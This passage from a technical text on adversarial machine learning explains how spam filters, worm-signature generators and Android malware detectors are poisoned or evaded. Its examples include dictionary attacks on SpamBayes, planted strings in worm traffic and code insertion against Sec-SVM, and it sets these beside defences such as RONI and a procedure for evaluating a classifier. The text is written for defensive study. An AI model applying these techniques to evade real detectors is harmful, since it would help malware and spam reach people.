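A malware detector that keeps up with new malware has to learn from new apps, and malware authors write some of those apps. Spam filters also retrain on mail that spammers send. This raises an old worry that the complexity added to make classifiers harder to evade may make them easier to poison.

There are plausible reasons to worry about poisoning. A designer who spreads the decision over thousands of features will include many that occur in only a handful of training items, so a few planted items can change what the classifier learns about them. A flexible rule can fit a few corrupted points that a stiffer rule would treat as noise. Frequent retraining, the usual remedy for drift, gives the attacker regular chances to supply such points. Experiments support the concern about rare features and, with exceptions, the one about flexible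 rules. They give little reason to think that spreading weights evenly makes poisoning easier in itself.

### Why rare words move most in SpamBayes

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, describe the calculation. It starts from

$$P_S(w) = \frac{r_{\text{spam}}(w)}{r_{\text{spam}}(w) + r_{\text{legit}}(w)}$$

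where r_spam(w) is the share of spam emails in the training set that contain the word w, and r_legit(w) is the share of legitimate emails that do. SpamBayes then pulls this value towards a prior guess x:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s + N(w)}\, x + \frac{N(w)}{s + N(w)}\, P_S(w)$$

Here N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, and s sets how much the prior guess counts. This is a mild form of regularisation, since the prior guess counts for more when fewer emails contain the word.

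Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, s is 1 and x is 0.5. "Meeting" occurs in 1,000 legitimate emails and 50 spam emails, while "parsnip" occurs in two legitimate emails and no spam. An attacker now sends emails that contain both words, and the filter learns those emails as spam.

| Word | Score before | After 1 attack email | After 100 attack emails |
|---|---|---|---|
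| "meeting" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| "parsnip" | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.98 |

To judge a new email, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words with scores furthest from 0.5 and combines their scores using a standard method for pooling independent statistical tests. By default, it accepts the email if the result is at most 0.15, blocks it if above 0.9, and otherwise labels it "unsure". Because the filter selects the most extreme scores first, "parsnip" now takes priority over "meeting".

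Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit rare words to poison the filter, because word frequencies have a long tail. Poisoning one rare word, such as "parsnips", achieves little because few emails contain it. But the next email will probably contain several rare words, so an attacker who poisons all the rare words at once will affect most mail.

### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter's training data by sending emails that contained an entire dictionary. They assumed that the attacker could write any message body but had little control over the headers, and that the filter would always learn the attack emails as spam. The second assumption is modest, since the emails are spam and an honest user would label them that way. The attacker's goal was to get so much legitimate mail blocked that the victim would turn the filter off.

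The best attack of this kind includes every word that the victim's correspondents might use, because adding a word to an attack email doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. Nelson and colleagues approximated this attack with a spelling dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet posts, which also contained slang and misspellings.

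They tested the attacks on the TREC 2005 corpus, which has 39,399 legitimate emails and 52,790 spam emails. With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails (about 1%) were enough for the Usenet version to get 36% of legitimate mail misclassified. Barreno and colleagues later repeated the experiment with training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination, so each attack took only about ten emails. This is what happened to legitimate mail:

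| Attack | Accepted | Labelled unsure | Blocked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Spelling dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The attack was less stealthy than the 1% figure suggests. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that when the Usenet attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original training mail. A filter that refused to learn from extremely long emails would stop this version. The attacker could switch to shorter emails, but each would cover fewer words, so the attack would need more of them.

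A *focused* attack needs far fewer words. The attacker wants the victim to miss one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and guesses some of the words it will contain. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 legitimate emails with a training set of 5,000 messages. An attacker who sent 300 emails and guessed only 30% of the words in the target changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

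SpamBayes is a simple classifier in most respects. It can't represent any interaction between words, and its hypothesis space is about as small as a filter with that vocabulary can have. What exposes it is the number of rarely seen features, together with a learning rule that lets every word in an email take the full blame for the label. A linear SVM trained on the same mail would share the blame out. Suppose it scores a 90,000-word attack email at −20 and has to raise this to 1. With a penalty on squared weights, the cheapest way is to raise each of the 90,000 weights by about 0.0002, which would add less than 0.05 to the score of a legitimate email with 200 of those words. Further copies of the same attack email would change almost nothing, because the SVM already classifies it correctly by a wide enough margin. (An attacker who knew that the target was an SVM would send something else.)

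### Planting features and then withdrawing them

The dictionary attack gets legitimate items blocked, but poisoning can also get harmful items accepted, even when every label in the training data is correct. Newsome, Karp and Song showed this in *Paragraph* for Polygraph, a system that automatically wrote signatures for computer worms. One of Polygraph's methods found the byte strings common to all the collected samples of a worm, then flagged traffic that contained all of them.

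The attacker fills unused parts of the worm with meaningless strings, including each one in a given copy with probability p. Some of them will turn up in every sample by chance and become part of the signature. With α planted strings and s samples, about αpˢ survive, so the share of new copies that lack at least one of them, and therefore get through, is

$$1 - p^{\,\alpha p^s}$$

With 400 strings, p = 0.995 and 100 samples, about 242 planted strings end up in the signature and 70% of new copies evade it. The strings didn't lengthen the exploit that Newsome and colleagues used, because 400 two-byte strings fitted into 800 bytes of padding that it already needed.

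A more patient attacker includes all 400 strings in every copy, waits for the signature, and then drops one string. Every copy now gets through until the system catches one and issues a new signature, and then the attacker drops another string. In a simulation with a million vulnerable computers, Polygraph stopped an ordinary shape-changing worm after it had infected about 0.5% of them. Dropping strings one at a time raised this to 33%, even though the simulation assumed that new signatures reached everyone instantly.

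This is partly a strong case against using many features. Hamsa, a similar system, stopped adding strings once its signature caused few enough false alarms, and under the same random planting it missed 5% of worm copies where Polygraph missed 70%. But most of the damage came from Polygraph's threshold. Its signature is equivalent to a linear classifier with even weights and a threshold so high that an item is accepted if a single feature is missing. Losing one string would barely affect a detector that flagged traffic with any 200 of the 400, though an attacker could still withdraw them all at once. Keeping meaningless features out of the model is better protection. Newsome and colleagues recommend watching a vulnerable server as the worm takes it over, to see which bytes the attack needs. Tong and colleagues found their conserved PDF features with a similar test.

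Weighted scores can also be poisoned. Polygraph could use naive Bayes, which divides each feature's frequency in worms by its frequency in normal traffic, then multiplies the ratios for all the features present in a request. Suppose the attacker picks ten strings that each occur in 5% of normal requests, usually together, and puts a random three of them in each copy of the worm. Each string then has a ratio of 0.3/0.05 = 6. A normal request with all ten strings scores 6¹⁰, while a worm scores 6³ times whatever its genuine features contribute. The normal request scores higher unless those genuine features are rarer than about one in 280,000 normal requests. The defender then has to choose between blocking these legitimate requests and missing the worm, and more samples don't help. Newsome and colleagues suggest that a spammer could do the same with words common in job offers, since few users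 would risk losing an offer.

### Do flexible models bend further?

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues tested the effect of flexibility by training two versions of each of several classifiers, one strongly regularised and one weakly, with similar accuracy on clean data. They then added poisoned images of handwritten 8s and 9s, carefully designed with full knowledge of the classifier, to a training set of 500 images until the poisoned images made up 20% of the total.

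The weakly regularised version was significantly more vulnerable for all four types of classifier that the researchers could attack in this way: linear SVMs, SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, which penalise squared weights and squared errors. On photographs of faces, the difference was significant for three of the four. The poisoned images had to look stranger to do much harm to the strongly regularised SVMs, while tiny changes were enough against the others.

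The mathematics of the linear SVM helps to explain this. Its weights are a sum over the training items,

$$w_j = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, x_{ij}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C$$

where αᵢ is the influence that training gives to item i, and C is the importance of errors relative to the penalty on squared weights. A small C therefore limits how far any single item, poisoned or not, can pull the weights. The two linear SVMs in the experiment had values of C that differed by a factor of 10,000.

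The same study found that the strongly regularised versions were also harder to evade, on both digits and Android malware, so a designer does not always have to give up one kind of security to get the other. But the rule holds only among classifiers of the same type. Random forests and neural networks, which can fit far more complicated patterns, resisted poisoning surprisingly well. Demontis and colleagues suggest that such models can memorise a few odd items without changing how they classify the rest. This is possible, but the evidence is weaker than for the linear models, because the attackers had no efficient way to design poison for these classifiers and had to reuse poison made for simpler ones. Poison generally transferred best between classifiers with similar levels of regularisation.

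How strong should the penalty be? If it is too weak, the classifier is easy to poison, and if it is too strong, the classifier underfits when nobody is attacking. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that earlier studies exaggerated the damage by fixing the strength in advance. A real defender can choose it after seeing how the classifier performs on a small set of trusted items:

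$$\min_{\lambda}\; L(\text{trusted items},\, w^*) \quad \text{where } w^* \text{ minimises the penalised loss on the poisoned training data}$$

L is the error of the resulting classifier and λ is the strength of the penalty. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks on images, the chosen λ rose as the attacker added more poisoned items, and the larger λ reduced their effect. The attacker knew the procedure and allowed for it. In neural networks, poisoning could harm the later layers more, and using a different λ for each layer could help.

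This method depends on the quality of the trusted set. If the attacker can contaminate that set too, the defender may choose the regularisation strength that suits the attacker. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also mention earlier results by Koh and colleagues in which stronger regularisation sometimes made detectors of unusual training items less effective.

### Poisoned feature selection

Reducing the number of features should remove the rare ones that attackers can manipulate most easily. But it also lets attackers corrupt the choice of which features to keep.

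In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues attacked three linear methods that detected malicious PDF files from counts of 114 keywords. LASSO penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so drops many features. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights and keeps nearly all the features. The elastic net combines the two penalties. The researchers trained each method on 300 files and added up to 75 poisoned ones, adjusting these step by step to do the most harm.

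With 75 poisoned files, LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%. The other two methods did slightly better. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did much less damage, so random labelling mistakes are a poor guide to what a deliberate attacker can do. Poison designed on a separate sample of 300 files worked about as well, so the attacker didn't need the real training data.

The effect on the selected features was more dramatic. To measure it, the researchers compared the k features with the largest absolute weights before and after poisoning, using

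$$I = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

where r is the number of features that the two lists share and d is the total number of features. Identical lists score 1, and lists that overlap only as much as random ones score about 0. For the top 30 of 114 keywords, a score of 0 means that about eight are the same. LASSO's score fell almost to zero with less than 5% poisoning.

Ridge regression kept more of its original list. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is partly because its weights are more evenly spread, so each training item has less effect on the selection. The results fit this explanation, but ridge regression also uses more features and has a different penalty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of even weights. A changed list isn't always harmful, because a detector can swap one keyword for another that occurs in nearly the same files and lose little accuracy. Carnerero-Cano and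 colleagues criticise the experiment for holding the strength of the penalty fixed during the attack, which they think makes the methods look more fragile than they are.

Xiao and colleagues describe another attack, which they didn't test, where an attacker poisons the feature selection so that the detector relies on features that are easy to change, and then evades it. A designer who had ranked features by how hard they are to change would lose the benefit of that ranking without any obvious drop in accuracy.

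### What a cap on the weights can do

A cap on the weights limits what an attacker can gain from a single poisoned feature. Suppose an attacker puts the word "zephyr", which occurs in no other training mail, in ten ordinary business emails that the filter learns as spam. If the text alone scores −4, an SVM with C = 1 can correct all ten errors by giving "zephyr" a weight of 5. Any legitimate email that mentions the word will then probably be blocked. With a cap of 0.5, the word can add at most 0.5 to the score.

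With the cap in place, training will also raise the weights of the ordinary words in the ten emails, or leave some of the errors uncorrected. This is usually the better outcome, because ordinary words also occur in thousands of clean emails, which push their weights in the opposite direction. However, the attacker can plant many words instead of one, and ten capped words can still add 5 to the score. A classifier that penalises only its largest weight does little to prevent this, for the same reason that it overfits easily. Combining a cap with a penalty on squared weights, as in Sec-SVM, is therefore safer.

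Defending against corrupted labels calls for spreading influence evenly across the training items, which even feature weights don't guarantee. When an attacker gets a few spam emails labelled as legitimate, the damage depends on how much influence αᵢ those emails have on the weights. An SVM often gives most of the influence to a few items near the boundary, so an attacker who can relabel those items gains the most. The designer can spread the influence over more of the training set by lowering C or by penalising the largest αᵢ, much as the infinity-norm SVM does with feature weights.

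Bagging, which made some spam filters harder to evade, can also reduce the effect of poisoned training data if each classifier is trained on a small sample. If 1% of the training emails are poisoned and each classifier is trained on 50 random emails, about 60% of the classifiers get no poisoned emails (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6), and they can outvote the rest if they are accurate enough. The usual bagging samples are as large as the training set, so practically every classifier gets some poisoned emails. However, it is hard to train classifiers on very little data when there are thousands of rare features.

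### Poison that arrives gradually

Periodic retraining lets an attacker move the classifier in steps too small to notice. Huang and colleagues describe attacks on a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic on a national research network and flagged unusual surges. The attacker added spurious traffic along one route during training, so the detector learned to treat large swings there as normal. When this increased average traffic on the affected links by 10% for a week, the share of later flooding attacks that the detector missed rose from about 4% to 28%.

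In a slower version, the attacker started with a little spurious traffic and increased it every week. Before each retraining, the detector removed traffic it classified as abnormal, but the previous week's spurious traffic had already shifted what it classified as normal. Growth of 5% or 15% a week significantly raised the share of missed attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks but was harder to spot.

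This detector had only 54 features, one for each link in the network, so a classifier can be easy to poison even without thousands of rare features. The attacker on the network could change only a few features, but by large amounts, while a spammer can use thousands of words at once but can do little with each word except include it or leave it out.

Features that are hard to imitate can still be vulnerable to poisoned training data. The intrusion detector Anagram records whether a byte sequence occurs in normal traffic, but not how often. A single packet in the training traffic therefore makes all of that packet's sequences count as normal, except those on the list of sequences from known attacks.

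### Rejecting training items that do harm

A defender can test each new item before learning from it. Barreno and colleagues call their version *Reject On Negative Impact*, or RONI. For SpamBayes it worked as follows:

1. Start with about 1,000 emails that are already in the training set. Set 50 aside for calibration, and draw three pairs of samples from the rest, each with 100 emails for training and 100 for testing.
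2. For each candidate email, train one filter on the 100 training emails and another on the same emails plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more legitimate emails, and how many more spam emails, the second filter gets wrong on the test sample. Average over the three pairs.
4. Do the same for the 50 calibration emails to see how much an ordinary email changes the results.
5. Reject the candidate if it does more harm than the median calibration email by over three standard deviations, on either kind of mail.

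RONI rejected every dictionary email. It was much less effective against focused attacks, because an email designed to block one future message has little effect on a test sample of other messages. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, RONI removed only 25% of the attack emails, and the filter still failed to accept the target 79% of the time.

On clean mail, RONI wrongly rejected 2.8% of legitimate emails and 3.1% of spam. If the effects of ordinary emails followed a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations would reject well under 1%, so a designer should measure this rate instead of inferring it from the threshold. After training on the remaining emails, the filter accepted 95% of legitimate mail, down from 97%, and marked most of the difference "unsure". It caught 87% of spam, up from 80%. Barreno and colleagues suggest that training on some ordinary emails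 harms the filter more than it helps.

Training with RONI took about 100 times as long, though the researchers hadn't optimised the code. They warn that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which a filter most needs, because they look so different from the old kind. Since RONI tests one item at a time, it will probably also miss poisoned items that do harm only in combination.

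An alternative is to leave the training data alone and adjust the filter's thresholds after each retraining. Nelson and colleagues found that this stopped the dictionary attack from getting legitimate mail blocked as spam, but the filter then labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when 1% of the training data was contaminated.

### A procedure for checking a classifier

The following checks are best done before choosing between candidate classifiers, since a classifier that is harder to evade may fail them.

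1. List everyone who can add items to the training data, and who decides the labels. A spammer can easily get spam into the training set of a personal filter but will struggle to get it labelled as legitimate. Huang and colleagues note that this is different for webmail, where an attacker can open accounts and mislabel messages on purpose.
2. For each feature with a noticeable weight, count the training items that contain it and the separate sources that they came from. Merge or drop features that rest on a few items from one source, or shrink their weights. Then repeat the evasion tests, because dropping features can make evasion easier.
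3. Collect a small set of items whose origin and labels are certain, and keep it out of the attacker's reach. Use part of it to choose the strength of the penalty and the rest to judge the result.
4. Poison copies of the training data at several rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Include items stuffed with legitimate features, planted features that later attacks leave out, flipped labels and, where possible, items optimised against the classifier. Repeat the whole training process each time, including feature selection and tuning.
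5. Record how many legitimate items each poisoned classifier blocks and how many malicious ones it accepts. Check a few important individual items as well, since a focused attack may not change the averages.
6. Apply a rejection test such as RONI and repeat steps 4 and 5. Run it on clean data too, and look at what it rejects, especially among recent kinds of attack.
7. Simulate several rounds of retraining with slowly increasing poison. Compare each new classifier with the original one on the trusted items, as well as with its immediate predecessor, because the change from one round to the next may be too small to notice.

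## Testing the classifier against adaptive attacks

Evening out the weights, or picking features that are hard to imitate, is meant to make attackers work harder, but a designer can only find out whether it does by attacking the classifier. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) recommends doing this at the design stage, by simulating attacks that the classifier may face in use. Because a weak attack makes any defence look strong, the result depends on how good the simulated attack is.

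### The security evaluation curve

Biggio and Roli recommend repeating the test with increasingly strong attacks and plotting a *security evaluation curve*. For evasion, the horizontal axis usually shows how many changes the attacker can make to each malicious item, and the vertical axis shows the share of malicious items that the classifier still detects. The tester fixes the threshold, for instance so that the classifier blocks 1% of harmless items, and then allows the attacker one more change at a time, as in the procedure for tuning Sec-SVM. The tester plots a separate curve for each assumption about what the attacker knows.

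The two ten-feature filters from earlier show how to read the result. Suppose half of the malicious items have all ten features and the other half have only the first five, and that both filters block the same share of harmless items. An attacker who knows the weights and can delete features produces these curves:

| Changes allowed | Uneven filter detects | Even filter detects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
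| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 to 5 | 0% | 50% |
| 6 or more | 0% | 0% |

The filters would perform equally well in a test with one change or six, but would differ by 50 points in a test with three. None of these tests alone would show that even weights protect half of the items well and the other half not at all.

The area under the curve is the hardness of evasion, the average number of changes an attacker needs:

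$$S = \sum_{m=0}^{\infty} A_m$$

As before, Aₘ is the detection rate when the attacker can make up to m changes. An item that the classifier already misses counts as needing no changes. The area is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the uneven filter and 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 for the even one. Because the area is an average, it doesn't show the easiest evasions, which appear where the curve first drops.

### Attackers who know about the defence

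*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the designer then changes the defence, the tester has to adapt the attack again. The final attack is like a test set, so adjusting the defence until it beats one particular attack is in effect training on the test set.

Designers often test their defences against adaptive attacks poorly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe that most papers proposing defences against altered inputs are quickly shown to be incorrect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have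 worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each one needs careful tuning to the defence.

A tester who tries several attacks should score each item by the attack that did best on it, because a real attacker can try them all. Suppose a detector is tested on ten files, and one attack gets files 1 to 4 past it while another gets files 5 to 8 past it. The detection rate is 60% against either attack alone but 20% against an attacker who tries both on every file.

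The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the choice of attack. Testing with an attacker who has full knowledge of the model gives the most cautious estimate of the effort needed to evade it, and that estimate still holds if the weights leak. Testing with an attacker who has to use a substitute model shows how much extra work is needed when the weights are secret. That figure depends on how much data the tester gives the attacker, and it will shrink as real attackers collect more. An attacker who knows nothing about the model might run a standard obfuscation tool or submit variants and observe the classifier's responses.

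A designer who had tested Biggio, Fumera and Roli's word-based spam filters only against an uninformed attacker would have overestimated the protection more than twentyfold.

The original test of Sec-SVM used an attacker who knew every weight, but it counted each feature change separately. An attacker adapting to even weights would look for a way to change many features at once.

### From feature vectors to working files

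The Sec-SVM test also changed only lists of features, not the apps themselves. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call these two settings the *feature space* and the *problem space*. An attack on a real item has to use changes the attacker can make, preserve the malicious behaviour, look plausible to a person who inspects the result and survive any processing before classification. For example, adding unused permissions to an app doesn't help the attacker if the detector strips them out first.

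Real changes also have *side effects*. If an attacker wants to change the feature vector x by δ, the altered item will usually have the features

$$x' = x + \delta + \eta$$

where η stands for the other features that change along the way. Suppose a spammer replaces the word "pills", which has a weight of 2, with a picture of the word. If the filter gives a weight of 1.5 to emails that contain pictures, the score falls by only 0.5. The attacker often can't predict η exactly, and it can push the score either way.

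Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if an attack on the feature vector also exists, provided that the feature-vector attacker has at least as much freedom. A feature-vector test with generous limits is therefore a safe way to check whether evasion is possible. It measures the effort evasion takes less reliably, because one action can change many features.

Suppose an app scores 4 and a detector blocks anything above zero. An uneven detector gives a few harmless-looking features a weight of −2.5, so the attacker only has to add two of them. An even detector gives every harmless-looking feature a weight of −0.5, so the attacker has to add eight. Now suppose the attacker can copy in a piece of code with ten harmless-looking features, only one of which has any weight in the uneven detector. This lowers the uneven detector's score by 2.5, which leaves the app blocked,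 but lowers the even detector's score by 5, which gets the app through. Even weights were not meant for dense attacks, which change many features at once, and inserting code in bulk is closer to a dense attack than a sparse one.

Real code is less convenient for an attacker, because some of the features it adds look suspicious. Inserting a lot of it can also break the app. Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier attack by Yang and colleagues began to fail after about ten modifications on average.

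The difference between feature vectors and real apps also affects training. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), the researchers retrained Drebin's SVM on altered feature vectors, but it still missed several kinds of attack that used real apps. Retraining on a real-app attack worked well against that same attack without much harm to ordinary detection, but this doesn't show that it would work against a different one. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024) still describes the effect of adversarial training on malware detectors as under-explored.

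### Later attacks on Sec-SVM

Pierazzi and colleagues tested Drebin and Sec-SVM with an attack that automatically copied code from harmless apps into malware, where the copied code never ran. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, trained both classifiers on two thirds of them and gave the attacker full knowledge of both classifiers.

Every altered app their software could build evaded the classifier it targeted. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, over 50 on average. But the finished apps differed little in size and other statistics from those that evaded the ordinary SVM, and most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features, as the original evaluation did, overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness.

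The 100% success rate excludes apps that the software failed to build. When the attack stopped as soon as an app got past the classifier, the software built 89.5% of the apps aimed at the ordinary SVM and 80.4% of those aimed at Sec-SVM. When the attacker wanted a wider margin of safety, the figures fell to 85% and 73.3%. Pierazzi and colleagues blame bugs in a research tool, and a determined attacker could presumably fix them. Still, larger insertions failed more often, so even weights did make the attack somewhat harder in practice.

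Sec-SVM was also worse at detecting unmodified malware in this study. Before any attack, the ordinary SVM caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, or 90%, while Sec-SVM caught 4,108, or 69%. If every failed build counts as a detection, the ordinary SVM would still have caught about 9% of all the malware after the attack and Sec-SVM about 14%. This improvement is small compared with the extra fifth of unmodified malware that Sec-SVM missed.

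The 21-point loss may not be typical. The researchers had to approximate Sec-SVM with different training software, and they say the training converged less well. Both classifiers used a threshold of zero, so they may have blocked different shares of harmless apps. In a more recent comparison, described below, Sec-SVM caught only two percentage points less malware than the ordinary SVM.

Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) published an extended version of the study under the same title. Using 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018, they again found that they could evade both classifiers within a few minutes per app. They also added experiments on adversarial training.

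Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), four of whom had worked on Sec-SVM, challenged part of this record in *DroidBreaker*. They ran the 2020 conference paper's original code on 100 malicious apps, and it built only four altered apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM. Those four apps installed but didn't run. The researchers traced the problem to incompatible software components, which may not have caused trouble in the original setup. After they repaired the code, the attack evaded both classifiers every time.

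They also built a new attack that made small, separate changes instead of copying large pieces of code. The table gives the average number of features each attack changed, for attackers who knew the classifier:

| Attack | Ordinary SVM | Sec-SVM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On feature vectors only | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| On real apps, small changes | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| On real apps, copied code: changes the attacker planned for | 5.0 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
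| On real apps, copied code: changes that resulted | 20.7 | 26.6 | 1.3 |

The first two rows match, so the new attack had almost no side effects, and the feature-vector test was realistic after all. Sec-SVM still required about six times as many changes, close to the ratio of 7.5 in the original experiment. But this advantage almost disappeared when the attacker used copied code, because each piece brought in many features whether or not the attacker needed them.

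Neither ratio is a good measure of the attacker's work, because a program can make six changes almost as easily as one, provided the app still works. Scano and colleagues tested whether apps still worked after the new attack by running 50 originals and their altered versions on a phone and comparing their behavior. The altered app behaved as before in 46 cases, and they attribute the four failures to other software. They report both 32 and 38 out of 50 for the repaired older attack.

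In a second set of experiments, the attacker did not know the weights or the features and could only submit altered apps and see their scores, up to 40 times per app. On apps from 2020 to 2022, an earlier attack of this kind, AdvDroidZero, evaded Drebin 31% of the time and Sec-SVM 33%. The new attack evaded each of them 95% of the time within ten queries. A designer who had tested only with AdvDroidZero would have thought both detectors fairly safe, but most of their apparent protection came from the weakness of that attack.

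Lack of knowledge increased the number of changes. The query-only attack altered an average of about 330 components (parts of the app such as permissions, web addresses and function calls) per app, compared with 8.6 for the informed attack. But the apps grew by only 0.65%, and Sec-SVM was no harder to evade than Drebin.

Incer and colleagues' classifiers would block attacks that only add code, because adding features cannot make a program look more benign to them. However, Pierazzi and colleagues note that in tests on Windows malware, the detection rate fell by an average of 13% and false alarms were frequent.

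### Where even weights rank in recent benchmarks

Researchers used to test each defence on different data with different attacks, which made the defences hard to compare. In 2025 the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a research network, ran a competition in which all the Android malware detectors faced the same tests. The training data were 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the test apps came from 2020 to 2022. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) report the results for their own winning detector and its competitors.

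The first track tested attacks on feature vectors. The attacker knew the Drebin features and could query the detector's scores without limit. In the second track, an attacker who knew neither the model nor its features altered real apps, changing up to 100 features. In both of these tracks, detectors could block at most 1% of harmless apps. The third track had no attacker and measured how well detectors performed as they aged over four test periods, using a score from 0 to 1 based on F1.

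| Detector | Harmless apps blocked | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes | Attack on real apps | Ageing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% | 0.78 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 0.77 |
| SVM with caps on unstable weights | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 0.76 |
| C-PCT (neural network) | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.62 |
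| Ordinary Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.79 |

Sec-SVM came second in the first track. Its ordinary detection was two points lower than Drebin's, but it caught 15% of malware after 25 changes, compared with Drebin's 0.5%. That is a real gain for a 2017 method that still produces a single linear rule. But a detector that misses 85% of altered malware isn't much of an obstacle to attackers, and Sec-SVM did little better against real apps. It did slightly worse than ordinary Drebin on ageing, as did the detector that Angioni and colleagues designed to slow ageing by capping unstable weights.

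The benchmark doesn't test attacks with fewer than 25 changes, where even weights should help most. In the original experiment, 15 changes were enough to do serious damage to Sec-SVM, and Scano and colleagues needed about six. A designer concerned about attackers limited to a handful of changes would have to run those tests separately.

The rankings also depend on the attack. C-PCT did almost as badly as Drebin after 100 changes to feature vectors, but it did three times as well as Sec-SVM when the attacker altered real apps. One of DeepTrust's component networks, tested alone, caught more malware than the full system after 25 changes (47% against 43%) but less after 50 (27% against 34%). The component network also blocked 1.7% of harmless apps, so it wouldn't have qualified for the competition.

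DeepTrust passes each app through a sequence of differently trained neural networks rather than spreading weight evenly across features. One of the networks gives the final score. As an attacker changes the app, the score can suddenly come from a different network, which makes it hard to tell which changes are helping. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute the protection to this unpredictability.

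It is also a reason for caution, because an attacker who knew the sequence could try to lower the scores of all the networks together. The competition's attacker didn't know it. DeepTrust lost less than one point to the attack on real apps, perhaps also because the attack was poorly suited to it. Scano and colleagues attacked four detectors with their stronger method, partly on the same data, but DeepTrust wasn't one of the four.

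A benchmark with a standard attack can show that a detector is weak, as it does for ordinary Drebin. But if Tramèr and colleagues are right that adaptive attacks need tuning to each defence, such a benchmark cannot establish how robust a detector is, and one that scores well should still be tested with a stronger attack.

### Signs that a gain is an artefact

The following signs should make a designer doubt a reported improvement.

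1. The classifiers block different shares of harmless items. In one of the DeepTrust experiments, a sequence of networks caught 40% of altered malware and an average of the same networks' scores caught 21%. But the sequence blocked 1.7% of harmless apps and the average only 0.5%, so some of the gain may come from a stricter threshold.
2. Detection rises when the attacker can make more changes. An attacker with a budget of ten can always use only five of them, so a rising curve means that the attack is searching badly.
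3. The classifier still detects malicious items after the attacker has had enough changes to copy a harmless item's features completely. Two items with identical features must get the same score, so the attack or the test code is probably faulty.
4. An attacker with a substitute model does better than one who knows the weights. The better-informed attacker could have used the substitute too.
5. The designer tested only attacks that existed before the defence, or only the attack used in training. Someone who wasn't involved in the design should try to break the finished version.
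6. The defence hides the score, randomises it or makes it jump. The tester should give the attacker direct access to whatever lies behind it and see whether the gain survives.
7. The number of changes goes up, but the attacker's time, money and failure rate don't. Pierazzi and colleagues found this pattern with Sec-SVM, apart from the extra failed builds.
8. The results leave out failed attacks, or count broken items as successful ones. When Scano and colleagues ran 50 altered apps that the designers of another attack had released, all 50 installed but only eight still worked properly. A tester should report how many items the attack started with, how many it managed to build, how many still worked and how many of those got through.
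9. There is no control. On VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 malware scanners, the share of scanners that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13% after the attack by Scano and colleagues. Merely signing the unmodified apps with a new certificate lowered it to 22%, so the attack itself accounts for only part of the drop.
10. Changing the defence's main setting makes no difference. In the competition's first track, two versions of the SVM with capped weights, one with a cap of 0.2 and the other with 0.8, have the same scores to four decimal places. Either the cap had no effect on any test app or someone tested the same model twice.
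11. The gain is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The competition used 1,250 malicious apps for its attacks, so a detection rate near 15% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and a lead of one or two points may be due to chance.

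## Detecting a successful evasion and retraining

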